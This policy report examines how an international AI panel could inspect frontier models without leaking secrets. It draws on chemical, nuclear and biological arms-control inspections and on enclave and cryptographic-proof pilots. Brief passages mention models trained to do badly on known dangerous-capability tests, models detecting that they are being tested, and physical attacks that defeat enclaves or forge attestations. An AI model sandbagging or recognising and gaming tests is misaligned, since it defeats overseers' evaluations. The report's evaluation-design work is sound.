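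An AI panel could face the same accusation after any theft from a developer it had visited. The panel could answer more easily if it and the host had both kept a record of what each member saw. Members who had never seen the stolen material could then show that they hadn't. The record would not help members who had seen the material, so limiting what members can see would protect them as well as the host.

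### The attempt on the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces the international ban on chemical weapons and holds confidential information from its member states, which include Russia. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew into Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. They hired a car and parked it at a Marriott hotel next to the OPCW's offices, according to HSToday. They set up equipment in the back of the car to break into the OPCW's wifi network.

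Dutch military intelligence stopped the Russian officers on 13 April, with help from the Dutch civilian service and British counterparts, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Dutch government made the case public that October, and Moscow denied it. BBC News' *Russia's GRU 'Targeted Chemical Weapons Watchdog OPCW'* reports that the OPCW was examining the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain at the time of the operation. That would explain Russia's interest, though the officers were caught before their actions revealed what they were looking for.

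Russia evidently wanted more than its membership of the OPCW gave it. A government with an expert on an AI panel might likewise try to break into the secretariat, especially if the panel had kept some material from that expert. The intelligence services of the OPCW's host country stopped the Russian attempt, but a panel that met in several countries could not count on equally capable protection in each. Even permanent UN buildings are hard to secure. In 2004 workers renovating a meeting room at the UN's Geneva office found a listening device, according to UN News' *UN Geneva office bugged*.

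### Which failures could happen to an AI panel

Spying by a member state is the best documented of the three failures, because the US government confirmed that it had kept intelligence gathered while helping UNSCOM. The evidence for the attempted break-in at the OPCW is also strong, since Dutch officers caught the team with its equipment, but the attempt failed. There is much less evidence of leaks by individuals. UNMOVIC acknowledges that some documents were lost, misplaced or stolen under the two Iraq commissions, without identifying a thief, and Iran has not proved its claims. Such leaks may still be common, because they are the hardest of the three failures to detect.

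The spying methods used in Iraq depended on staff who spent months in the country and on equipment that stayed behind, so they would be of little use against a developer whose visitors only read reports in a supervised room. A similar risk would arise if a panel brought its own hardware or software into a data centre to test a model, since a member state could have tampered with it. The host could avoid this by supplying the equipment, but the panel would then need a way to check that the host had not rigged the test.

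UNSCOM's dependence on governments for its staff is more relevant to a multinational AI panel, because governments also choose most of the nominees who advise the *International AI Safety Report*. If such nominees had confidential access, a government could ask its nominee for a test result instead of using hidden antennas, and the individual's leak would also be spying by a member state. This is the most serious risk for a multinational panel, and the inspectors' history is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

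A break-in could happen to any panel whose secretariat keeps confidential files, whoever its members are. It is also the easiest of the three to guard against, by not giving the secretariat copies. Treaty bodies have developed confidentiality rules and managed access (inspection under negotiated limits), which reduce what inspectors take away.

The record also gives developers outside the United States a reason for caution. In the best-documented case, the United States misused an international body, and the reports about Blix's phone concerned the United States and its close allies. China could cite UNSCOM if a panel with American members asked to see a Chinese developer's training records. Those records might show how far the developer had relied on distilling American models, which the US government would want to know. A panel that wanted to examine models from both countries would therefore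 need to protect Chinese secrets from American experts as well as American secrets from Chinese experts.

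## How treaties limit what inspectors can learn

The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, works under much stricter rules than UNSCOM did. The convention, in force since 1997, lets a host hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons as long as it can still show inspectors that it is obeying the ban, an arrangement called managed access.

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that states have declared. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member can also request a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, where it suspects a violation. Because a rival could get inspectors into a secret facility this way, the treaty sets out in detail how the host can protect itself.

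### A challenge inspection, step by step

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accusing state names the site and the rule it thinks the host has broken. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. No citizen of either state may join the inspection team. The accusing state can send an observer, who may contact their embassy throughout the inspection. The observer can enter the site only as far as the host allows.

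The team and the host then negotiate a perimeter. The host may reject the accuser's boundary, but its alternative must enclose the whole requested area, so it cannot use the negotiation to exclude a building. The team must reach the site within 36 hours of entering the country. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Including the 12 hours' notice, up to five days can pass between the host learning of an inspection and admitting the team.

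Starting 12 hours after the team arrives, the host must record every vehicle that leaves. Once inspectors are at the site, they can check outgoing vehicles, but they cannot search people or private cars. These rules make it hard to remove a nerve agent production line. They would do little at an AI company, where an employee could carry a model's weights out on a drive, or delete a log without taking anything out of the building.

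A recent case in Syria, though not a challenge inspection, shows how evidence can disappear when a visit is delayed. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base that might count as chemical weapons. It postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syria promised to investigate.

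Inside the perimeter, the team and the host negotiate what inspectors can see in each place. The host can clear papers from offices, log off computers and cover equipment with shrouds. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the alleged violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

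A host with many sensitive buildings can offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors choose five. The host keeps the other 15 closed but cannot know in advance which ones they will be. This method is better at finding widespread activity than rare activity. If the host is making weapons in one building, the inspectors have a 25% chance of picking it. If it is making them in four, the inspectors have about a 72% chance of picking at least one.

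A chemist may be able to work out a company's process from a sample. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the host's staff normally take the sample while inspectors watch, and the inspectors analyse it on site where possible. In a challenge inspection, the host can limit the analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals and the substances they break down into. If a sample contained a valuable new catalyst that wasn't on the list, the inspectors would learn only that no listed chemicals were present. If they need outside analysis, at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must do it, and any unused material is returned.

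A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 hours unless the host country agrees to extend it. The host then sees a draft of the report and can ask the OPCW, which carries out the inspection, not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons.

### Protecting secrets after the visit

Other rules, in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, cover what inspectors write down and remember. The annex is as binding as the treaty's main articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW must collect as little information as it can and show confidential material only to staff who need it. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the site they describe. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and they also have a general duty, with no end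 date, not to disclose what they learned.

These rules have not prevented every leak. In 2019 an internal document about the OPCW's inquiry into an attack on the Syrian town of Douma appeared online. An investigation for the OPCW concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules. Both men disagreed with the inquiry's conclusions, and nobody has shown that they were working for a government. A scientific panel could face the same problem, since a member who thinks a published assessment misrepresents the secret evidence has a motive to reveal that evidence.

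The penalties for leaking would do little to deter someone with a government's protection. The OPCW's Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company could not claim compensation from it for a lost trade secret. The organization also faces attacks from outsiders, and blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign between its Council's sessions in October 2025 and March 2026.

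### The right to refuse named inspectors

The OPCW sends its members the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject any of them and need not give a reason. It can also reject an inspector later, with 30 days' notice. But once the OPCW has told a state about an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone on the inspection team, so it cannot use objections to stall. If a state's refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council.

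An AI developer could use a similar right to keep out a panel member it distrusted, but the exclusion would do more harm than it does in chemical inspections. The OPCW can replace a rejected chemist with another and get an equally useful result. The UN's AI panel has two American and two Chinese members. If the United States refused the Chinese members and China refused the Americans, the panel could still visit developers in both countries, but neither government would have one of its own citizens to vouch for what the panel had seen in the other country. The Convention creates the same problem by excluding citizens of both the accusing and accused states from challenge inspection teams, and partly makes up for it by admitting an observer from the accusing state.

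### Limits that the United States added

In 1998 Congress added further protections to the law that applies the Convention in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, samples that inspectors collect in the country may not go to a laboratory abroad. An FBI agent accompanies most inspection teams. The president can object to an inspector as a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision. The president may also refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection might threaten national security interests. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant before the inspection can go ahead.

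The Convention contains no such presidential veto. Under its terms, a host may cover its secrets but must provide access, and inspectors decide whether a sample needs outside analysis. Any other member could cite the American law to claim a veto of its own.

The law suggests how far the United States would go to protect AI secrets. Although the Convention already had detailed safeguards and the country had joined it voluntarily, Congress wanted the president to have the final say. An AI panel without a treaty should expect to visit American developers only with the government's permission.

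### Thousands of routine inspections and no challenges

The OPCW carried out its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015. It carried out another 1,682 from 2016 to 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and 200 in 2025, bringing the total to about 4,900. It planned 210 more for 2026.

Companies have long admitted inspectors from many countries, and no inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's trade secrets to a government. But the visits are much less intrusive than the treaty allows. Inspectors took samples in only six of their 200 industry inspections in 2024, and in about 3% of industry inspections since 2015. Leaks may also have gone undetected, because investigators would seldom detect information that an inspector had memorised.

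No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that accuses a rival risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". Inspectors have practised the rules for entering a suspected secret site only in exercises, so nobody knows how well the rules would work against a host that wanted to hide something.

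### Yes-or-no answers about nuclear warheads

A host can cover the secret parts of a chemical plant and show inspectors the rest, but almost everything about a nuclear warhead is secret. One solution is an information barrier, which measures an object and shows the inspector only whether it passed.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted the agency to confirm that they had removed plutonium from their weapons programmes. The agency's inspectors came from many countries, including some without nuclear weapons, so they could not be allowed to learn how a warhead works.

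In a typical design, an operator places a sealed container in the machine. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons the container gives off, which could reveal details of the weapon. A computer inside a shielded case checks three things: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The inspector sees a green or red light for each check. The agreed amount has to be well below the true amount, or the threshold would reveal how much plutonium the container holds.

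Each side has to trust an inspection machine that the other could have rigged. Inspectors might hide a memory chip in it, much as American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment. A host might build a machine that passes everything it checks. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical machines and let inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, addresses a simpler version of this problem. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the observed country can inspect the aircraft to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or provide its own aircraft.

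In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a plutonium component from a real weapon. The Trilateral Initiative produced a model agreement for using such systems, but neither the United States nor Russia signed an agreement based on it or put weapons material under this kind of inspection.

These machines still measure the secret before hiding it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way to avoid this. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

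The method compares a warhead with another that inspectors already trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and detectors count how many arrive at each point. The pattern would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the count needed for a genuine warhead to bring it to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead should let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. The host preloads the first detector with 700 and the second with 300. With a genuine warhead, both finish at about 1,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the pattern. If someone has removed material and 450 neutrons reach the first detector, it finishes at about 1,150, far outside the usual random variation of about 32.

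A host could cheat by preloading one set of detectors to suit a fake warhead. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the one under test. A cheating host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3% chance of getting through five rounds undetected.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested their idea with computer simulations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Sébastien Philippe and colleagues used real neutrons and detectors to distinguish arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Nobody is publicly known to have tried the method on a warhead, and no treaty uses it.

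### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added them. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with the host controlling what they saw. They would also have investigated suspected violations under managed access.

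On 25 July 2001 the United States told negotiators that it would not accept the draft protocol, even with changes. Its representative, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would be unlikely to detect cheating, would weaken existing export controls, and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. A visitor to a biodefence laboratory might learn, for example, which germs a country could not yet protect its soldiers against.

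Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and others held practice visits during the 1990s, some at drug and vaccine factories. They generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets and still give inspectors useful information. But the inspectors were friendly and had no reason to steal anything, and most of the governments involved wanted a protocol. These visits are better evidence that a host can protect its secrets than that inspectors could then catch a determined cheat.

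Graham Pearson and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics called the American decision to reject the draft "a huge mistake based on illusions" in the title of their 2001 reply. They argued that the draft protected confidential information at least as well as the chemical treaty, which American companies already accepted. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists complained in *Allergic Reaction* (2001) that the United States had helped to weaken the draft and then rejected it as too weak.

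That September The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, both as defensive research. The report led some critics to suspect that Washington was protecting these projects more than its drug companies. The report did not prove this. The objection that inspections would miss cheats was reasonable either way, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

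Industry also had more reason to support the chemical treaty than the biological protocol. American chemical manufacturers backed the treaty partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The protocol offered drug companies no comparable benefit, and their main American association opposed random visits. An AI panel would offer developers even less, since they would not lose access to any market by refusing.

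The negotiations collapsed, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. The American refusal is only partial evidence that fear of spying can block an agreement, because American officials also thought the inspections would not work. But it shows that a country with a leading industry may refuse to take part even when the rules let it control most of what inspectors see.

### Using these rules for an AI panel

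Managed access could work for an AI panel with a narrow question. Suppose a developer states that its model never helped with a certain kind of cyberattack in 10,000 test runs. Panel members could choose 100 of the records at random and read them with the technical details covered. If the model had helped in 3% of the runs, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If it had helped in 0.1%, they would have only about a 10% chance. The developer would also have to commit to a fixed set of records before learning which ones the panel would read, for instance by depositing a digital fingerprint of the whole set. Otherwise it could alter the records, even with only a few hours' notice.

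A scientific panel's questions are usually broader than a chemical inspector's. Chemical inspectors know before they arrive which substances they are looking for, so the host knows what it can safely cover. Panel members reading test records might notice that the model seems to recognise tests, and then want to see its chain of thought and perhaps its training data. The host could not have known in advance that these were relevant. The panel would have to negotiate with the host again for each new question, and if it had to ignore everything outside its original question, it would miss some of the most important findings.

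A panel can also combine yes-or-no answers to learn more than any single answer reveals. If it could ask whether a model scored above 50 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capabilities, then above 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and so on, it could work out the score to within about a tenth of a point in ten questions. A host would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as the detail of each answer. Software versions of the information barrier have this weakness too.

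A bigger difficulty is that the answer to an inspector's question may itself be secret. An honest chemical company wants everyone to know that it isn't making weapons, and a successful warhead inspection confirms only what the owner already declared. But if a panel asks whether an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network, a "yes" is itself hazardous information about the model's capabilities. An information barrier can hide how the model did it, but the panel's members still learn the answer.

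The treaty methods are therefore most useful for checking claims developers have already made public. A panel could check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether the published scores match its records, and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. The UN panel now takes much of this on trust. It could ask American and Chinese developers the same questions without learning much that either country needs to hide.

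## Trials of access that keeps the underlying secrets hidden

Treaty negotiators wanted a machine that could check one fact about a warhead and reveal nothing else. Since 2024, AI companies, national institutes and cryptographers have tried similar ideas on AI models. Developers can also use simpler safeguards: a supervised room and a query interface that keeps a log. Each method protects some secrets better than others.

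| Safeguard | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Hazardous capability findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Safe if visitors can't reach the machines that hold them | Visitors learn whatever the documents contain | Visitors learn whatever the documents contain |
| Logged query interface | Hard to copy, though outputs can help to train another model | Mostly safe | Assessors learn what they discover |
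| Secure enclave | Safe if the hardware works as intended | Safe if the developer's code stays hidden | The developer need not see the test, but somebody receives the result |
| Cryptographic proof | Safe if the proof is zero-knowledge | Mostly safe, though a proof may show a model's size and design | Anyone who checks the proof learns the result |

### Supervised rooms

In a supervised room, visitors read documents or use a model on the host's computer, which has no internet connection. Staff keep phones and cameras out and check the notes visitors take away. The host has to trust visitors not to repeat what they remember, and visitors have to trust that the records they see are complete and genuine.

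In 2024, OpenAI agreed to provide such a room for authors suing it over copyright. Under terms filed in court that September, the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect training data on a secured computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office and take notes, but could not copy the data. A developer can therefore open closely held records even to its opponents when a lawsuit requires it, although these visitors were under an American court's jurisdiction.

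The host also controls the machines that visitors work on. That November The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI separately, complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased, apparently by accident, search results that the newspaper's experts had saved on a machine the company provided. A panel would want to keep its own copy of its results, which the host would want to check before it left the room.

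Reading is also slow. A person who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 90,000 words daily. The records of 10,000 test runs, at 1,000 words each, would take that person about 111 days, or 40 people about three days. Members would probably have to read a sample or rely on search tools that the host supplied.

### Query interfaces that keep a log

A query interface keeps the model on the developer's machines and gives each assessor a personal account. The developer can limit the number of requests, refuse some kinds and record the rest. It can also give assessors more than ordinary users get, such as a fixed menu of measurements on the model's activations that returns only a summary. Logging can't stop an assessor from passing on an answer, but if the answer turns up elsewhere, the developer knows who received it.

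But a log also gives the developer a copy of the test. If the prompts end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, its score on that test will mean little. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has seen the exam questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. For tests of dangerous abilities, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the worse possibility that a developer who knows the test could train its model to do badly on those particular tasks.

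A developer could promise to keep no log, but then nobody could trace a leak. One compromise would be to encrypt the log and split the key between the developer and the panel, so that neither could read it alone.

### How an enclave hides both the model and the test

A secure enclave lets a developer and an evaluator combine their secrets on one machine without showing them to each other. The chip's maker builds a secret number into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory so the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, a step called attestation. Before sending anything, each side can check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the agreed software.

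A query interface is enough to hide a developer's weights from testers. An enclave also hides the test from the developer and gives the tester evidence of what software ran. This matters most when the test itself is sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national-security information that could leak to a partner. With a working enclave, an American institute could run such an evaluation on a Chinese model without revealing the questions to the model's developer.

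OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds privacy software, ran a first pilot in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used one of Nvidia's H100 chips to run GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Neither the model nor the data was secret, so a leak would have done no harm. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher.

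### An enclave test from start to finish

In 2026 OpenMined's software, PySyft, ran a test in which both sides had real secrets. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation. It used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects that included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. No model had ever processed them. According to Trask and colleagues, an evaluation of this kind goes through seven steps:

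1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code.
2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange imitation versions of the model and the test to practise on.
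5. Each side sends its real material into the enclave over an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, software confirms that they use only basic operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen. It then shuts down.

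In its test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself, while Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model, using its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but because Trask and colleagues do not report the scores, it does not show whether hiding the prompts changed the outcome. Running the same prompts later through Google's ordinary interface would have helped to answer that, but would have exposed them. The pilot also did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model down. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5%, which comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, the maker of the chips.

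### Who has to trust whom

The method assumes that the owner of the machine and the maker of the chip won't work together against a user. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran it, and AVERI had to trust Google in other ways too. Google couldn't rewrite all of its code to use only open-source components, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't check some of the code. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm what was in it, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

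These weaknesses put AVERI's prompts at greater risk than Google's weights, which never left Google's cloud. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would load its best model onto a machine that a foreign government or the UN controlled.

In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeated leading enclaves from Intel and AMD when the attacker had physical access to the machine. These attacks cast doubt on the claim by Trask and colleagues that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. TEE.fail worked against the Intel technology that Google's pilot relied on and the AMD technology that the 2024 pilot had used, and it also undermined the protection of Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what these products are designed to stop.

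That may be an acceptable risk for a company that rents computers from a reputable cloud provider, but it is a poor one to take when the machine's owner is a state, or a company that a state can compel. If a developer's government wanted the evaluator's prompts, it could attack a machine in the developer's building. An attacker who obtained the chip's secret could also forge an attestation, so the evaluator would see a valid signature on software that copied everything. If the machine were in the evaluator's country, the model's weights would be at risk instead.

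Two rivals could keep the machine in a room they both guard, much as treaty inspectors seal equipment, but they would then depend on physical security as well as encryption. They would also have to agree on a chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and a Chinese developer might doubt that they would refuse a secret request from the US government. American developers would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip.

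### The distance to frontier scale

Trask and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier-class", although it was the cheapest model in a family that Google released in 2025. They do not give its size, but it ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. They note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights. At the same precision, storing one trillion weights would take 13 such chips, not counting the extra memory needed to run the model.

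An evaluation at that scale needs many enclaves that exchange data over encrypted links, which neither pilot tried. A larger system also creates new ways for information to leak, since the timing of messages between chips may reveal something about a model's design even if nobody can read the messages.

The human work may be harder to reduce. After the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues concluded that legal agreement and code review were the main bottleneck, not computing. Two governments that distrusted each other would presumably take longer over both. More trials are likely, because NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers' and data owners' secrets.

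### Cryptographic proofs about a model

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, without anyone having to trust a chip's maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights generate that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the proof can check it, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, they learn nothing else about the weights. Unlike an enclave, a proof doesn't hide the test from the developer, who still sees the prompt.

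Until recently such proofs were practical only for small models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers obey rules on the pace of AI development.

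Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve runs at about 111 tokens a second on one H100 for passages of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, proofs for a test of 10,000 such passages would take about 26 hours. By default, each proof covers only the next token after the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with one letter. A looser optional check covers a whole reply, but a reply that the developer had cut short would still pass.

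Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of provable inference at 70 to 95 times, relative to simply running the model. A panel could accept that for a sample of test questions, but hardly for an AI agent that works for hours and produces millions of tokens.

FlashProve's model is closer to frontier size than any in the enclave pilots, but the gap to frontier systems is wider in other respects. Only about 16 billion of Maverick's weights are active for any one token, and 1,024 tokens is less than two pages of text. FlashProve proves the behaviour of a simplified copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The copy's top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If such differences were independent, a 100-token answer would be unchanged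 less than 0.1% of the time, even at the lower rate.

The copy's answers can differ from the original model's without being worse. Solberg's own system, Sable, uses a similar copy, and on two of the three models he tested, the copy scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a broad test of knowledge. Anthropic ran no such comparison for FlashProve, and a panel would need one before treating a proven score as evidence about the model on sale.

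Sable also shows the risk of proofs that are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the calculation. It proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6 cents, but Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. A single test of 10,000 prompts would require more than half that many, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

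Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof about a simplified copy cannot show what a company's service actually ran. His system checks random samples of the original calculation. At its default settings, a developer could skip almost half of the work on every response and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation. The largest model for which Song reports a full proof of this kind has only 0.6 billion weights.

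Other researchers are working on proofs about training, which would help a panel check how a developer made a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion. If that rate held, a trillion weights would take 34 to 39 hours.

Neither a proof nor an enclave can show that the developer submitted the right model. A developer could commit to a weaker version and truthfully prove that this version failed a hacking test. If the model is on sale, the panel could compare the committed model's answers with those that customers receive. If the model is unreleased, there are no customer answers to compare, and the panel would need training records or testimony from someone inside the company.

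### What a result gives away

Even if all these tools worked perfectly at frontier scale and kept the weights in place, a rival could still learn a great deal from an informative result.

Suppose a developer in a rival state is considering an attempt to build a model that can break into well-defended networks. In this invented example, the attempt would cost 10 units and be worth 30 if it succeeded. The developer puts the chance of success at 20%, so the expected return is 6 units and the developer doesn't try. Then a panel member reports that an American model already has this ability. If the news raises the estimated chance to 60%, the expected return becomes 18 units and the attempt is worth making. The member changed the rival's plans by confirming only that the ability exists, which required no access to weights, prompts or training methods.

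The news would have changed little if the American model's developer had already announced the ability. The danger is greatest when an unreleased model has an unannounced ability, which is also when governments would most like an early warning.

### Coarser, later or reviewed results

A host can make a result less useful to a rival, but usually makes it less useful to the panel as well.

The simplest way to keep secrets hidden is to release less detail. Suppose panel members see only whether a model's score on a hacking test is low (under 25), medium (25 to 74) or high (75 or more). They would miss a large improvement from 30 to 73 in a year because both scores are medium, while a small one from 74 to 76 may cause needless alarm because it moves the model into the high band. The host could also combine several developers' results and report only that at least one model had an ability. That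 would hide which developer is ahead, but the rival in the example would still learn that the ability was possible.

Delay works better against that kind of inference. If a rival would have discovered in nine months that an ability was possible, holding the result back for six months cuts the rival's advantage to three. But governments also get the warning six months late. The delay has to apply to panel members as well as to publication, because a member who sees the result early can report it early. The delay may also last longer than the host intended, since a result that just missed the UN panel's annual report could wait another year unless the panel put it in a brief.

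Microsoft has used both remedies, expulsion and reduced access, with Chinese companies. It gives security firms early notice of flaws in its software so they can prepare defences, and in 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm for leaking this information. After hackers attacked its SharePoint software in July 2025, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Bloomberg reported that these firms would instead get a general description when Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the programme, but nobody has publicly shown that one led to the attacks. The affected firms remain in the programme but have lost much of their head start.

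The third remedy is for the host to review the panel's notes and drafts before they leave. A reviewer who is supposed to remove only dangerous details could also remove an embarrassing result. Outsiders cannot easily tell which was removed, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November 2026 assessment. The panel could at least publish how many passages the host removed and whether its members agreed with the reasons.

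Review is also hard to combine with the double-blind design, in which the developer never sees the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. In the AVERI test, Google could not have removed a dangerous answer before AVERI read it. A panel and a developer could agree on an automatic grader that runs inside the enclave and releases only a score, so that nobody sees a working attack. But the panel could not check the grader for mistakes, or read the answers for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested.

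## Who governments and companies have allowed to see frontier models

Supervised rooms and secure enclaves help a panel only if a government and a developer let its members in. No government is known to have decided whether to give an international panel deep access, but governments and companies have repeatedly decided which foreigners may use the most capable models. For 18 days in June 2026, the United States required a licence before any foreigner could use two of these models.

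### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

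A Bloomberg report republished in News Times (2026) says that Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreigners access without a licence. He used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department sends these letters to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and had often used them to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

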